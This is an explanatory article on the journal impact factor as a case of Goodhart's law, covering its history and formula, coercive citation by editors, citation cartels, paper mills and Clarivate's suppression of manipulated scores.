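# The journal impact factor as an example of Goodhart's law in debates about AI

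## What the impact factor measures and how it became a target

The journal impact factor (JIF) is a yearly score for academic journals, roughly the average number of citations in a given year to each article a journal published in the previous two years. The information company Clarivate publishes the scores in its database *Journal Citation Reports*. *Journal Citation Reports 2026* (2026) has metrics for 22,643 journals. Librarians consult the JIF when choosing subscriptions. Many universities consult it when choosing professors, which gives researchers, and the editors who want their papers, a reason to care about the number itself. The JIF has therefore become a stock example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

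### A tool for choosing journals

The phrase "impact factor" is older than the journal score. In *Citation Indexes for Science* (1955), the American information scientist Eugene Garfield proposed an index in which a reader could look up a scientific paper and find every later paper that cited it, as lawyers could already do for court cases. He wanted scientists to be able to check quickly whether anyone had criticised a paper before they relied on it. As a trial, he searched more than 500 articles in one journal for references to a famous paper by the endocrinologist Hans Selye, and found 23. He used "impact factor" to mean the influence of that one paper, and suggested that such a figure might reveal more about a scientist than a count of publications.

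Garfield's company, the Institute for Scientific Information, launched the Science Citation Index in the early 1960s and had to decide which journals to cover. Choosing them by number of articles would have favoured large journals and missed small ones that everyone in a field read. In *The History and Meaning of the Journal Impact Factor*, Garfield (2006) recalled that he and a colleague, Irving Sher, created the JIF to avoid this problem. In 2004, the *Annual Review of Immunology* had a JIF of 52.4 because the 51 articles it had published in the two preceding years drew 2,674 citations. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had more than ten times as many citations but a lower JIF, 38.6, because it had published 744 articles.

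The first published ranking of journals by impact factor appeared in *Citation Analysis as a Tool in Journal Evaluation* (Garfield, 1972). Garfield used about a million references from the last quarter of 1969 to estimate how many times authors that year had cited each journal's 1967 and 1968 papers, then divided by the number of items the journal had published in those two years. He used a two-year window because a typical cited paper was cited most in the two years after the year it came out. Correcting for size changed the order a great deal. Only 75 of the 152 most cited journals were also among the 152 with the highest impact factors.

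In 1972 Garfield listed library budgets, scientists' reading lists and feedback for editors among the uses of citation data, but added that "perhaps the most important application" lay in science policy and the evaluation of research. The common account of a librarians' tool that fell into the wrong hands is therefore a little too simple. Garfield's remark was about citation analysis in general, though, and Garfield was more wary of using a journal's score to judge a person. By 2006 Garfield was calling it "rather dubious" to estimate a paper's citations from its journal's JIF, and warned of "inherent dangers" in evaluating individuals that way, but did not rule the practice out. Ideally, evaluators would read each article, but Garfield conceded that most of them do not have the time, and quoted with approval another writer's view that the JIF is imperfect but that nothing better exists.

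### The formula

Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026), issued in June, defines the current score as follows:

2025 JIF = (citations made in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 or 2024) ÷ (number of articles and reviews the journal published in 2023 and 2024)

The citations come from the journals, conference proceedings and books in Web of Science, Clarivate's citation database. Since the 2025 release, Clarivate has excluded citations to and from retracted papers, but it still counts the retracted papers themselves in the denominator.

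For example, a journal that publishes 100 articles and reviews a year has 200 in the two-year window. If those 200 items receive 400 citations during the following year, the journal's JIF for that year is 400 ÷ 200, or 2.0.

The denominator counts only "citable items", which are pieces Clarivate classes as articles or reviews, but the numerator counts citations to everything the journal printed, including editorials, letters and meeting abstracts. If the invented journal also runs a letters page, and authors cite those letters 20 times, the numerator rises to 420, the denominator stays at 200, and the JIF becomes 2.1. The JIF is therefore not quite an average, because the numerator includes citations to items that the denominator leaves out.

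Clarivate defends the broad numerator by arguing that every reference to a scholarly publication acknowledges influence. That is a fair reason to count citations to letters, but it does not justify leaving letters out of the denominator. For that, Clarivate argues that across many journals, the items with the marks of scholarly work (an abstract, a reference list, data, a certain length) are consistently the ones that attract citations. Its staff sort material by journal section, and no single feature is decisive.

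Researchers disagree about how much the mismatch distorts the score. Garfield thought the effect was small because authors mostly cite letters and editorials in the year they appear, before the JIF window opens. He believed it affected only a small group of leading medical journals. Uncounted material can make up most of what those journals print. In 1999 the American medical journal *JAMA* published 1,905 items, of which Garfield counted 370 as articles. The Norwegian researcher Per Seglen was more critical. In *Why the impact factor of journals should not be used for evaluating research* (1997), he called the computation flawed and wrote that a journal with meeting reports, interesting editorials and a lively correspondence section could have a greatly inflated JIF.

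### How good a proxy it was

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something people value but cannot easily measure. The JIF usually stands in for some mixture of a journal's quality and its influence, and it worked fairly well as a rough guide to journals within one field. The best journals in each specialty tend to be the hardest to get into and to have high JIFs, and most of them had their reputations before the JIF existed. Jinzhong Yang, who defends the JIF in the published debate *Promotion and tenure for medical physicists should be based on article specific measures and not on journal impact factor*, cites a survey in which American specialists in internal medicine rated nine general medical journals as evidence that the JIF correlates with quality and reputation. This support is weaker than it looks, because doctors who already know the scores may rate accordingly.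 Garfield also reported that rankings within a field hardly changed when the two-year window was replaced with one of one, seven or fifteen years.

A JIF of 2.0 means little unless the reader knows the journal's field. An article in biochemistry has about twice as many references as one in mathematics, and biochemists cite newer work, so more of their citations fall within the JIF's two-year window. Seglen reported that, as a result, the recorded citation impact of mathematics was only a quarter that of biochemistry.

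Most of the criticism, though, concerns the step from journal to paper. Citations within a journal are very unevenly spread. In the biochemical journals that Seglen examined, the most cited 15% of articles received half of all citations, and the most cited half received 90%. If the invented journal followed the same pattern, its 400 citations would fall like this:

| Articles in the window | Citations they receive | Average per article |
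|---|---|---|
| Top 30 | 200 | 6.7 |
| Next 70 | 160 | 2.3 |
| Bottom 100 | 40 | 0.4 |

A committee that credits each of these papers with the journal's impact factor of 2.0 gives the bottom hundred five times the citations they earned, and the top thirty less than a third. Seglen objected that this hides the differences an evaluation is supposed to find. The early evidence on how individual scientists' work related to their journals' scores came from only 16 senior researchers. Zhang, Rousseau and Sivertsen (2017), in *Science deserves to be judged by its contents, not by its wrapping*, repeated the analysis on more than 18,000 publications by Norwegian biomedical scientists, and their results supported Seglen's.

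Waltman and Traag (2021), in *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles*, argue that the skew in citations does not settle whether the impact factor can be used to judge individual papers, though many critics think it does. They reason that a committee wants to know a paper's value, which nobody can observe directly, and that the paper's own citation count is also only a proxy for it. If luck plays a large part in which papers attract citations, that count may be a worse guide than the impact factor.

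Their example has 200 papers, 100 of high value and 100 of low value, in two journals of equal size. Peer review has sorted the papers fairly well, so journal A has 80 of the good ones and journal B has 20. Suppose that 90% of good papers and 10% of weak ones become highly cited. A committee that selects the 100 highly cited papers then gets 90 good ones, while one that selects everything in journal A, which has the higher JIF, gets 80. If citations are noisier, and 70% of good papers and 30% of weak ones become highly cited, selecting by citations yields only 70 good papers, while selecting journal A still yields 80. In this example, the journal is the better guide whenever citations sort papers less reliably than the journal's reviewers did.

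The skew could arise because the papers in a journal differ greatly in value, in which case the JIF misleads, or because luck gives papers of similar value very different citation counts, in which case it may not. Waltman and Traag do not claim to know which explanation is closer to the truth, and they expect the answer to vary with the field, the journal and the age of the paper. The case for the JIF is strongest for recent papers, which have had little time to collect citations and are often the ones a promotion committee has to judge.

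They argue that the JIF can be more accurate than the citations it is made of because errors in the counts for single papers largely cancel out over a whole journal. This requires the errors to be random. Citations that an editor has arranged do not cancel out, because they all raise the score.

### From the library to the promotion committee

Pressure to raise the JIF was visible by the 1990s. Seglen described a proposal in Italy to use JIFs to make senior academic appointments less subjective, their occasional use in the Nordic countries to evaluate individuals, and reports from Canada and Hungary that funding was tied to them. Scientists were already changing where they published, sometimes passing over a specialist journal that suited the work better. Editors felt the pressure too. In *The Impact Factor Game* (2006), the editors of *PLoS Medicine* admitted that they were interested in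 their journal's forthcoming first JIF because authors kept asking what it would be.

In December 2012 a group of editors and publishers met in San Francisco and drew up the Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA). They asked institutions not to use the JIF "as a surrogate measure of the quality of individual research articles" or to assess a scientist's contributions. One of their reasons was that citations within journals are skewed. Waltman and Traag reject that statistical argument but share some of the concern behind the declaration. They would prefer critics to focus on how open the JIF is to manipulation and how its dominance affects research.

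Several years later, the declaration had had little visible effect on promotion rules in North America. In *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure evaluations*, McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues (2019) searched 864 documents from 129 universities in the United States and Canada for the JIF and close equivalents such as "high-impact journal". They found such terms at 23 of the 57 research-intensive universities (40%), 7 of the 39 that mainly award master's degrees, and none of the 33 undergraduate institutions. Of the 30 universities with a mention, 26 had at least one document that supported using the JIF, 4 had one that urged caution, and none prohibited it. Nineteen associated the JIF with quality.

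These figures could be too high or too low. McKiernan and colleagues left out vaguer phrases such as "top-tier journal", which may well refer to the JIF, and we can't tell from written rules how committees actually decide. Some rules, however, use the JIF very directly. An institute at Loyola University multiplied each paper's citations by the JIF of its journal, and described the result in its guidelines as an incentive to publish in the best journals. Under that rule, a paper with ten citations scores 20 if it appeared in the invented journal and 40 in a journal with a JIF of 4.0.

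Taiwan's medical schools use scoring systems for promotion that give more credit for papers in higher-ranked journals. According to *Academic Promotion of Physicians in Medical Schools*, an associate professor in primary health care needed the equivalent of 4.6 papers in the field's top-ranked journal to become a full professor, or 30 papers in its lowest-ranked one (both figures are medians across schools). McKiernan and colleagues note that institutions in some countries pay their staff for publishing in journals with high JIFs, and call this an extreme example of how the metric may distort incentives.

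Publishers also advertise their journals' JIFs to attract authors. If a journal charges a fee for each article it accepts, more submissions can bring in more income, so a higher JIF may be worth money to the publisher as well as to the author.

More recent evidence covers far more of the world and is more mixed. *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, published in *Nature* in 2025, analysed 532 policies on promotion to full professor from universities and government agencies in 121 countries. Publication and citation metrics were fairly common. But the Global Young Academy, whose members carried out the study, reports in *GYA members and alumni publish Nature article exploring academic success* that policies covering about three-quarters of the world's researchers did not explicitly mention citations. Times Higher Education's *Global South professorial promotions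 'rely too much on metrics'* emphasised that poorer countries depended more heavily on numbers. These findings do not measure the JIF alone, and a rule can reward publication in highly ranked journals without mentioning citations. They do suggest that the pressure is uneven and that the JIF is far from a universal condition of promotion. Clarivate still found it necessary in 2026 to repeat that journal scores are not meant for assessing individual papers or researchers.

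Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it invites corruption and distorts the process it was supposed to monitor.

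Goodhart's wording is the most useful of these for the JIF because it focuses on the regularity that has to hold, which here is that journals that choose good papers tend to collect more citations per paper. This regularity can last only while better papers are the main way to get more citations, and editors have found other ways, from requiring authors to cite the journal to printing more of what the formula favours. For the invented journal, 200 extra citations from any source in the database would raise the JIF from 2.0 to 3.0, even if its papers were no better.

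## Editors who make authors cite the journal

The easiest way for an editor to get extra citations is to ask for them. Suppose the editor of the invented journal tells authors to add one reference in each of this year's 100 papers to something the journal published in the previous two years. The 400 citations become 500, the denominator stays at 200, and the JIF rises from 2.0 to 2.5 with no change in the research. For a journal of any size that publishes about the same number of papers every year, each required reference per paper adds half a point. A growing journal gains more, because it has more new papers to cite a smaller stock of old ones.

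Coercive citation is an editor's demand that authors add citations to the editor's journal, for no scholarly reason, as a condition of publication. Rice (2012), in *How journals manipulate the importance of research*, quotes a letter from an editor of the journal *Leukemia* to an author whose paper was close to acceptance. The editor wrote, "You cite Leukemia once in 42 references," and then asked for more citations to the journal.

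Other letters are harder to judge. In a comment on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, one researcher posted a rejection in which the editor wrote that the paper seemed to suit another journal better, and that its lack of references to the editor's journal confirmed this. The editor may have been right about the paper's subject, but the letter still gives the author a reason to include a few such references next time.

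### Asking the authors

Eric Fong, a management researcher at the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH), received two of these requests early in his career. UAH reports that he added the citations because he needed the publications for tenure, and that he resolved to study the practice once he was tenured. He and a colleague, the economist Allen Wilhite, emailed a questionnaire to about 50,000 academics in business and the social sciences. They published the results in *Science* as *Coercive citation in academic publishing* (2012).

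The researchers counted a request as coercive only if the editor steered the author towards the editor's own journal without indicating that the manuscript had missed relevant work or suggesting particular articles. They received 6,672 replies from American researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business, according to The Conversation. About 40% of respondents knew of the practice, and one in five of all respondents said an editor had tried it on them. Although 86% thought it inappropriate, 57% said they would add superfluous citations before submitting to a journal with a reputation for demanding them. An editor with that reputation can therefore gain citations without leaving written evidence of a demand.

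Editors were more likely to target junior researchers and papers with few authors, and the problem was worse in business than in the social sciences. Fong and Wilhite had expected editors to choose people who were unlikely to complain. An assistant professor without tenure badly needs the publication, and a request to a sole author annoys only one person.

The figure of one in five may overstate how common the practice is, because only about 13% of the people who received the questionnaire answered it, and someone with a grievance against an editor has more reason to reply. In the extreme case, if nobody who ignored the email had ever met the practice, the true share would be under 3%. The figure is also a share of people over five years, not a share of papers. Some respondents may have misremembered which journal the request came from, or misread an honest suggestion. An employee of the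 Academy of Management, some of whose journals respondents had named, raised the problem of recall in the comments on a Scholarly Kitchen post. The post's author agreed that a single report against a journal proved little, but thought it suspicious when scores of people independently named the same one.

The comparisons between groups are more reliable than the total. Self-selection could produce the gap between business and sociology only if aggrieved business scholars were much more likely to reply than aggrieved sociologists, and there is no obvious reason why they would be.

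Fong and Wilhite (2017) extended the work to medicine, the natural sciences and engineering in *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research*, published in *PLOS ONE*. Over five years they sent four waves of questionnaires to more than 110,000 academics in 18 disciplines at American universities, and about 12,000 (10.5%) replied. This time 14.1% reported coercion, and over 90% called it inappropriate. More than 40% said they would pad their references for a journal known to expect it.

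The overall figure fell from 20% to 14.1% because the second study added other fields, so the fall does not show that editors were behaving better. The second study's answers about coercion from business and the social sciences came from a 2010 survey wave, and Wilhite and Fong had already used some of them in the *Science* paper. Because of this overlap, the second study is only partly a check on the first.

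After allowing for how much each person published, Fong and Wilhite estimated that the odds of having faced coercion from an editor were about 43% higher for assistant professors than for full professors, and about 9% lower for each additional co-author. In marketing the odds were nearly four times the average across disciplines, and in mathematics they were about a fifth of the average. The odds were also above average in ecology and engineering, so the problem was not confined to business schools.

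Fong and Wilhite had expected obscure journals to coerce authors most, because they had less reputation to lose, but respondents more often named journals with stronger citation records. This held even among the top 30 journals in each field. Perhaps editors of good journals are especially tempted by the chance to rise further, or perhaps years of coercion had helped to put those journals near the top. Fong and Wilhite could not tell which explanation was right. They also expected the practice to spread within a field, because a journal that climbs the ranking pushes down competitors whose editors don't coerce authors.

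### Looking for traces in the citations

Coercion should leave a mark that does not depend on anyone's memory. An editor who wants a higher JIF needs citations to the journal's last two years and has no use for citations to its older papers. Chorus and Waltman (2016), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Impact Factor Biased Journal Self-Citations*, used this difference to build a simple ratio. It concerns journal self-citations, which are citations from one paper in a journal to another paper in the same journal:

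ratio = (self-citations as a share of all citations to the journal's last two years) ÷ (self-citations as a share of all citations to the five years before that)

Suppose that self-citations normally make up 10% of the citations to the invented journal, whatever the age of the cited paper. The ratio is then 1. Inside the window, 40 of the 400 citations are self-citations. The editor's new rule adds 100 more, so self-citations now make up 140 of 500, or 28%. The share for older papers stays at 10%, so the ratio rises to 2.8.

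Chorus and Waltman calculated the ratio for thousands of journals in each year from 1987 to 2015, leaving out those with too few self-citations to give a reliable figure. Little changed until about 2004, when high ratios started to become more common:

| Year | Journals | Ratio above 2 | Ratio above 3 | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1,520 | 12.6% | 2.3% | 1.47 |
| 2004 | 2,686 | 10.8% | 2.5% | 1.41 |
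| 2015 | 4,767 | 18.9% | 5.6% | 1.68 |

An average above 1 can have innocent causes. A researcher who wants to test a result from a recent issue may well send the new paper to the same journal, and new ideas tend to spread first among the readers of the journal that published them. Chorus and Waltman think that such causes account for a steady average of about 1.4, and that coercion, along with extra citations added by authors who expect it, is an obvious candidate for the later rise. They point out that interest in the JIF had started to grow a few years before the rise, but call all this circumstantial evidence. The set of journals also changed from year to year, so some of the increase could have come from journals new to the database.

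They checked the ratio against the journals that respondents had named in the 2012 survey. For the 64 journals that at least two people had named and that had enough data, the average ratio was 1.93, compared with 1.54 for social science journals in general. Of the ten with the most reports for their size, five had ratios in the top tenth of their field, but two were below the median. The ratio is useful for deciding which journals to investigate, but it can't show whether a particular editor has done anything wrong.

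The two kinds of evidence also agree less well across fields. Chorus and Waltman found the highest ratios in the life sciences, but Fong and Wilhite's respondents in medicine were less likely than average to report coercion. Either the ratio reflects much besides coercion, or the survey missed some coercion.

Fong and Wilhite proposed leaving self-citations out of the JIF. The JIF's publisher already offered a version without them, but a journal could advertise whichever figure was higher. Dropping the ordinary version would remove the reward for a letter like the one from *Leukemia*. It would do much less to stop an editor who runs several journals from having authors in one cite another.

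### The *International Journal of Surgery*

In March 2026, the news site Retraction Watch described such a case in *Controversial editorial practices boost plastic surgeon’s publishing empire*. The *International Journal of Surgery* (IJS) belongs to a group of journals that Riaz Agha, a plastic surgeon in London, founded and sold to the publisher Wolters Kluwer in 2022. Agha still edits several of them, including IJS. These journals instructed authors to name and cite the reporting guideline they had followed. A reporting guideline sets out what a certain kind of paper should include. Agha and colleagues had written several and published them in IJS.

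According to Retraction Watch, a researcher in Indonesia submitted a case report to one of the sister journals in 2022. Agha replied that it needed changes, including a citation of Agha's own guideline for case reports, and the researcher added one. In 2024, 1,509 of the 1,568 papers in the *International Journal of Surgery Case Reports* cited Agha's work. Agha and colleagues also updated their guidelines every two years, so authors could usually cite a version recent enough for the citation to count toward the JIF.

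Lokman Meho, who studies citation statistics at the American University of Beirut, calculated the effect for 2022, when the JIF of IJS peaked at 15.3. Three guideline papers were cited 1,185 times that year, which added 3.4 points. Those figures imply that the JIF was based on about 350 articles (1,185 ÷ 3.4), so fewer than 1% of the journal's articles accounted for 22% of its score. Two COVID-19 reviews, also by Agha and colleagues, added about five more points.

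| | JIF of IJS for 2022 |
|---|---|
| As published | 15.3 |
| Without the three guideline papers | 11.9 |
| Without the guideline papers or the two COVID-19 reviews | 6.9 |

The guidelines helped bring IJS close to *JAMA Surgery*, the top journal in the field, which had a JIF of 16.9. The reviews, which the rule did not require anyone to cite, gave a larger boost. The rule also does not account for all of the 3.4 points, because some authors would have cited the guidelines anyway. However, IJS also published guidelines by other groups that had appeared in several journals at once, and Agha asked authors to cite the IJS version. Meho's figure for three papers excludes those citations.

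The rule has a reasonable defence, since authors who follow a guideline have used someone's work, and a citation tells readers which version they followed. Mario Malički, who works on research rigour at Stanford University, told Retraction Watch that he supported broad requirements to cite guidelines, and that rankings could easily exclude such citations. He also thought it "very likely" that some journals gained prestige this way. Meho agreed that guidelines often deserve citation but objected to requiring it regardless of context.

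This makes the case less clear-cut than the letter from *Leukemia*, where the editor offered no scholarly reason. The reason makes no difference for the JIF, though, because a citation that an author had to include is weak evidence that the journal chooses good papers, even if the rule behind it was sensible.

Retraction Watch suggested that the citation rule and a requirement to use a paid study registry that Agha had founded seemed to serve his financial interests. It noted that a high JIF lets a publisher charge more, and that IJS charges $3,900 for a research article or review, almost twice the fee at one of its sister journals. Agha did not respond to requests for comment.

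In 2024 Agha launched a separate publishing company, Premier Science, and began publishing new versions of the guidelines there. The old journals kept the citation requirement, so their authors now cited another publisher's journal, and those citations no longer raised the JIF of IJS.

In April 2026 Wolters Kluwer dropped the rule at IJS. "Citation of the guidelines is no longer a requirement," a spokesperson told Retraction Watch, adding that the journals had previously asked authors to cite every guideline they used, whoever wrote it. Meho welcomed the change but said the rule's effect on impact factors would not reverse quickly and authors may still respond to strong guidance. Some of the guidelines that authors had to follow still contained instructions to cite them, and the publisher said it was working to remove such contradictions.

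### A hold is not a suppression

Clarivate had already put IJS and five sister journals on hold on 19 March, a week after the investigation appeared, Retraction Watch later reported. In its public notice, Clarivate referred to concerns about the quality of the content, and a spokesperson declined to give details. The timing suggests a connection with the investigation, but Clarivate has not said that the citation rule was the reason.

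During a hold, Clarivate stops adding a journal's new papers to the Web of Science, the database behind the JIF, while it checks whether the journal still meets its standards. Clarivate describes the hold as "a neutral mechanism for review" that presumes no misconduct. Under its *Editorial policies, category change requests, and appeals process*, Clarivate adds the missing papers if the journal passes. If the journal fails, Clarivate leaves those papers out and removes the journal from coverage, and the journal loses its JIF. The publisher normally has to wait two years before applying again.

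When Clarivate suppresses a journal's JIF, it withholds the number for a year because of abnormal citation patterns, and it names the pattern. The list that Retraction Watch (2025) published includes a reason for each journal, such as self-citation. A hold can be based on a wider range of concerns, including poor peer review, and may end with the JIF intact.

Clarivate says that it eventually removes about 85% of the journals it puts on hold. It removed *Cureus*, a very large medical journal, after a hold of about a year, and the journal lost its JIF, according to Retraction Watch. Clarivate kept *Heliyon*, another very large journal. Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions* (2026) describes a hold that lasted from September 2024 to May 2026 and ended after the journal had retracted more than 650 papers.

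Clarivate was still evaluating IJS when Retraction Watch reported the hold. The hold also covered the sister journals whose authors supplied so many of the citations. While it lasted, citations in those journals' new papers did not count towards any journal's JIF, because Clarivate was not indexing the papers. If the journals passed the evaluation, Clarivate would add the papers to its database and count their citations.

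## Review articles, editorials and citation cartels

An editor can also raise a journal's JIF without asking its authors for anything. The invented journal starts with 400 citations to 200 citable items, and each row below makes one change:

| Change | Citations | Citable items | JIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 200 | 2.0 |
| 25 reviews with eight citations each replace 25 ordinary papers | 550 | 200 | 2.75 |
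| One editorial cites all 200 recent papers | 600 | 200 | 3.0 |
| One review in another journal cites 100 of them | 500 | 200 | 2.5 |

None of these changes makes the journal's research papers any better, but some are much easier to defend than others.

### Reviews

A review article summarises the research on a subject, and authors often cite one review in place of the dozen papers it covers. Reviews therefore tend to get more citations than reports of new research. The *Annual Review of Immunology*, which publishes only reviews, had a higher JIF in 2004 than the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Seglen objected to the JIF partly because reviews are so heavily cited. At the *International Journal of Surgery*, the two COVID-19 reviews added about five points to the JIF in 2022. If the score was based on about 350 articles, those reviews must have drawn roughly 1,750 citations.

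Publishing more reviews is often legitimate, because newcomers to a subject need them and a researcher who cites a review has usually used it. But a committee makes a mistake if it uses the new score of 2.75 to judge one of the 175 ordinary papers left in the window, which still average two citations each.

Clarivate also publishes the Journal Citation Indicator, which deals with this problem by comparing each paper with others of the same field, age and type, so a review is compared only with other reviews. If a review in the invented journal's field normally gets eight citations and an ordinary paper gets two, replacing a typical ordinary paper with a typical review doesn't change the indicator.

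### Editorials and the denominator

An editorial that cites each of its journal's citable items in the JIF window once raises the JIF by exactly one point, whatever the journal's size, and doesn't add to the denominator.

In 2007 *Folia Phoniatrica et Logopaedica*, a small journal on speech and voice, published an editorial that cited every article it had published in 2005 and 2006. Its editors, Harm Schutte and Jan Švec, were protesting against the way some countries used the JIF to judge research. The journal's JIF rose from 0.66 to 1.44, and the company that published the scores at the time left it out of the next two editions of *Journal Citation Reports*.

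Editors can also try to shrink the denominator. In *The Impact Factor Game*, the editors of *PLoS Medicine* described their discussions in 2006 with Thomson Scientific, which then owned the JIF, about which of their articles were citable. They worked out that the same citations could give them a first JIF as high as 11 if only research articles counted, or below 3 if nearly everything in the magazine section counted too. They concluded that the rating process was "unscientific, subjective, and secretive".

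Clarivate has since published the features it looks for when classifying items. It accepts requests to reclassify items until 1 August each year and then updates the scores once. If the invented journal persuades Clarivate that 40 of its 200 items are commentary, citations to those 40 still count, so the JIF rises from 2 to 2.5 (400 ÷ 160). Even correct requests will tend to push scores up, because publishers have a reason to look for items that Clarivate has wrongly counted and no reason to report items it has wrongly left out.

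### Two cartels

A citation cartel is two or more journals whose papers cite each other, or one of them, at abnormal rates within the JIF window. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, the first known cartel dates to 2012 and involved four biomedical journals. Phil Davis, who writes about publishing for the blog, exposed it.

Davis began with a 2010 review article in *Medical Science Monitor*. Of its 490 references, 445 were to papers in another journal, *Cell Transplantation*. All 445 dated from 2008 or 2009, the two years that counted towards that journal's 2010 JIF. Of the other 45 references, 44 were to papers from the same two years in *Medical Science Monitor*. Three of the review's four authors sat on the editorial board of *Cell Transplantation*.

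Two of those editors also published a review in *The Scientific World Journal* that year. It cited 96 papers from *Cell Transplantation*, again all from 2008 and 2009. Davis calculated that without the two reviews, the JIF of *Cell Transplantation* would have been 4.1 instead of 6.2. Because the reviews appeared in other journals, none of these 541 citations was a journal self-citation, so excluding self-citations from the JIF would not have removed them. In 2012 the JIF's publisher, by then called Thomson Reuters, withheld the scores of *Cell Transplantation* and both journals that had carried the reviews.

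The journalist Richard Van Noorden reported the Brazilian case in *Nature* the following year. Several Brazilian medical journals had published articles containing hundreds of references to recent papers in one another. Mauricio Rocha-e-Silva, who edited one of them, *Clinics*, said openly that the purpose was to raise their JIFs. He blamed the government agency that evaluates Brazil's graduate programmes for giving them credit according to the JIFs of the journals where their researchers published. Brazilian journals had low JIFs, so researchers sent their best work abroad, which kept the JIFs low. Thomson Reuters suppressed the JIFs of four Brazilian journals in 2013.

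The editors' complaint about the agency was reasonable, but their remedy could attract better papers only through an inflated impact factor. It also pushed honest competitors down the rankings.

### How Clarivate looks for these patterns

Clarivate tests separately for self-citation and for citation stacking, its name for the cartel pattern. For self-citation, it measures the share of citations to a journal that come from the journal itself, and the share of the journal's references that point back to it. It also ranks every journal in its subject category with and without self-citations, and calls the difference between the two ranks distortion. The Russian journal *Media Education* had the highest self-citation share in Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025). It supplied 92% of the citations behind its own JIF, and its rank shifted by 35% when Clarivate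 removed them.

The stacking test looks at a donor journal, whose papers give the citations, and a recipient journal. Clarivate checks what share of the recipient's JIF citations comes from the donor, and what share of the donor's citations to the recipient falls inside the JIF window. It also looks for individual articles in the donor that cite almost nothing but the recipient. It exempts new journals because they have only recent papers for others to cite.

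The published lists suggest that self-citation would be the safer way for the invented journal to cheat. If 40 of its original 400 citations were self-citations, the editorial raises the total to 240 of 600, or 40%. Every journal that Clarivate suppressed for self-citation in 2018 had a share of at least 45%, and every one in 2025 had at least 49%. The review in the other journal supplies only 100 of 500 citations, or 20%, but in 2025 Clarivate suppressed a pair of journals over a share of 17%. These figures cover only journals that Clarivate caught, so they don't show exactly where its limits are. A patient cartel could also spread the 100 citations over five journals, so that each supplied only 4%.

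The Scholarly Kitchen argued in 2018 that the limits were far too generous. It inferred them from journals that had lost their scores, and found that a journal could raise its JIF nearly fivefold, reach first place in its category and still avoid suppression. But it reported that suppressed journals cite themselves much less once their scores return, which suggests that the penalty works on the journals that receive it.

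Clarivate suppressed 20 journals in 2018, 14 for self-citation and 6 for citation stacking. The number rose to 33 in 2020, fell to 10 in 2021 and 3 in 2022, then rose to 4 in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 20 in 2025. In the Chinese-language interview *Nandita Quaderi* (Zhang, 2026), Quaderi, the editor-in-chief of Web of Science, put the 2026 figure at 8. That is about one in 2,800 of the journals in the 2026 release.

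These counts are a poor guide to the amount of manipulation. Until 2020, Clarivate's self-citation test focused on extreme outliers. That year Clarivate started comparing journals with others in the same subject, so the jump to 33 may reflect the stricter test. A low count in a later year could mean that editors behave better, or that they have learned what Clarivate looks for.

### Objections from publishers and small fields

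Publishers often deny that anything improper happened. In 2025 Clarivate suppressed *Chemical Methodologies*, published by the Iranian company Sami Publishing, and *Applied Organometallic Chemistry*, published by Wiley. The Wiley journal had supplied 17% of the citations behind the Iranian journal's JIF, and 87% of its citations to that journal fell inside the JIF window. Sami's chief executive, Sami Sajjadifar, told Retraction Watch that the decision was "very wrong and dangerous". He attributed the citations to an overlap in subject matter and denied any ties to Wiley or its journal. Wiley said an internal investigation had found no integrity issues, and it appealed.

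This pattern can appear without anyone planning to help a journal. In a comment below the Retraction Watch report, Alexander Magazinov wrote that he had warned the Wiley journal in 2024 about six of its articles, which together contained at least 809 citations to one researcher's work. If he is right, some of that journal's odd citation patterns may come from people trying to raise their own citation counts, with gains for other journals as a side effect. Clarivate says that it isn't accusing anyone of wrongdoing when it withholds a score, which is sensible because motives can't be determined from citation data.

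The strongest complaint came from historians of economics in 2018. *History of Economic Ideas* had published a survey of work in the field from 2015 and 2016, which happened to be the two years that counted towards the 2017 JIF. The field is tiny, and citations from *History of Economic Ideas* made up 64% of one leading journal's JIF citations and 56% of another's. Clarivate suppressed all three journals.

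Nicola Giocoli, who edited *History of Economic Ideas*, wrote in the comments on The Scholarly Kitchen that the other two journals bore no responsibility. Other historians commenting there argued that a survey of this kind will be flagged in any small field, and that Clarivate should simply have removed the one article from its count. One of them complained that Clarivate had given the journals no warning. A defender of *Archives of Budo*, a martial arts journal suppressed that year for self-citation, similarly argued that much of the relevant literature was the journal's own because no other journal on the subject had a JIF.

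The historians were right that the survey was ordinary scholarship, but it still inflated the two journals' scores. A JIF that gets more than half its citations from one article is a poor measure of a journal, whatever the article's purpose, so Clarivate had good reason not to publish it. Excluding the article's citations would have been fairer to the historians. But if Clarivate did that in every case, a real cartel would risk only being returned to the score it would have had without the scheme. Clarivate now notifies publishers before each release and considers appeals based on data.

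### Papers made for sale

Clarivate's tests look for unusual citation patterns within or between journals, but paper mills, businesses that fabricate research papers and sell authorship of them, can spread their citations more widely. Richardson and colleagues describe brokers who connect the mills to a network of cooperating editors and authors.

In 2026 Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, and colleagues used a text classifier to score how closely 33,159 papers resembled known paper-mill products. The papers were published between 2012 and 2023 in 20 leading journals of molecular cancer research. The classifier flagged 4,085 of them, or 12.3%, according to Xu's (2026) Chinese-language report *Paper-Mill Fakes Are Cited Twice as Often as Real Papers*. *Nature Cancer* was the only journal with no flagged papers.

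The flagged papers received up to twice as many citations as the others, and the gap was widest in the first few years after publication, when citations count towards the JIF. Flagged papers also tended to cite other flagged papers. Barnett's explanation is that customers who buy a paper get citations as part of the deal. The team estimated that flagged papers raised the two-year citation rate of the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research* by 10% to 21% a year. The journal's publisher, BMC, told Xu that it was reviewing the findings, but declined to say whether suspect papers had raised its journals' scores.

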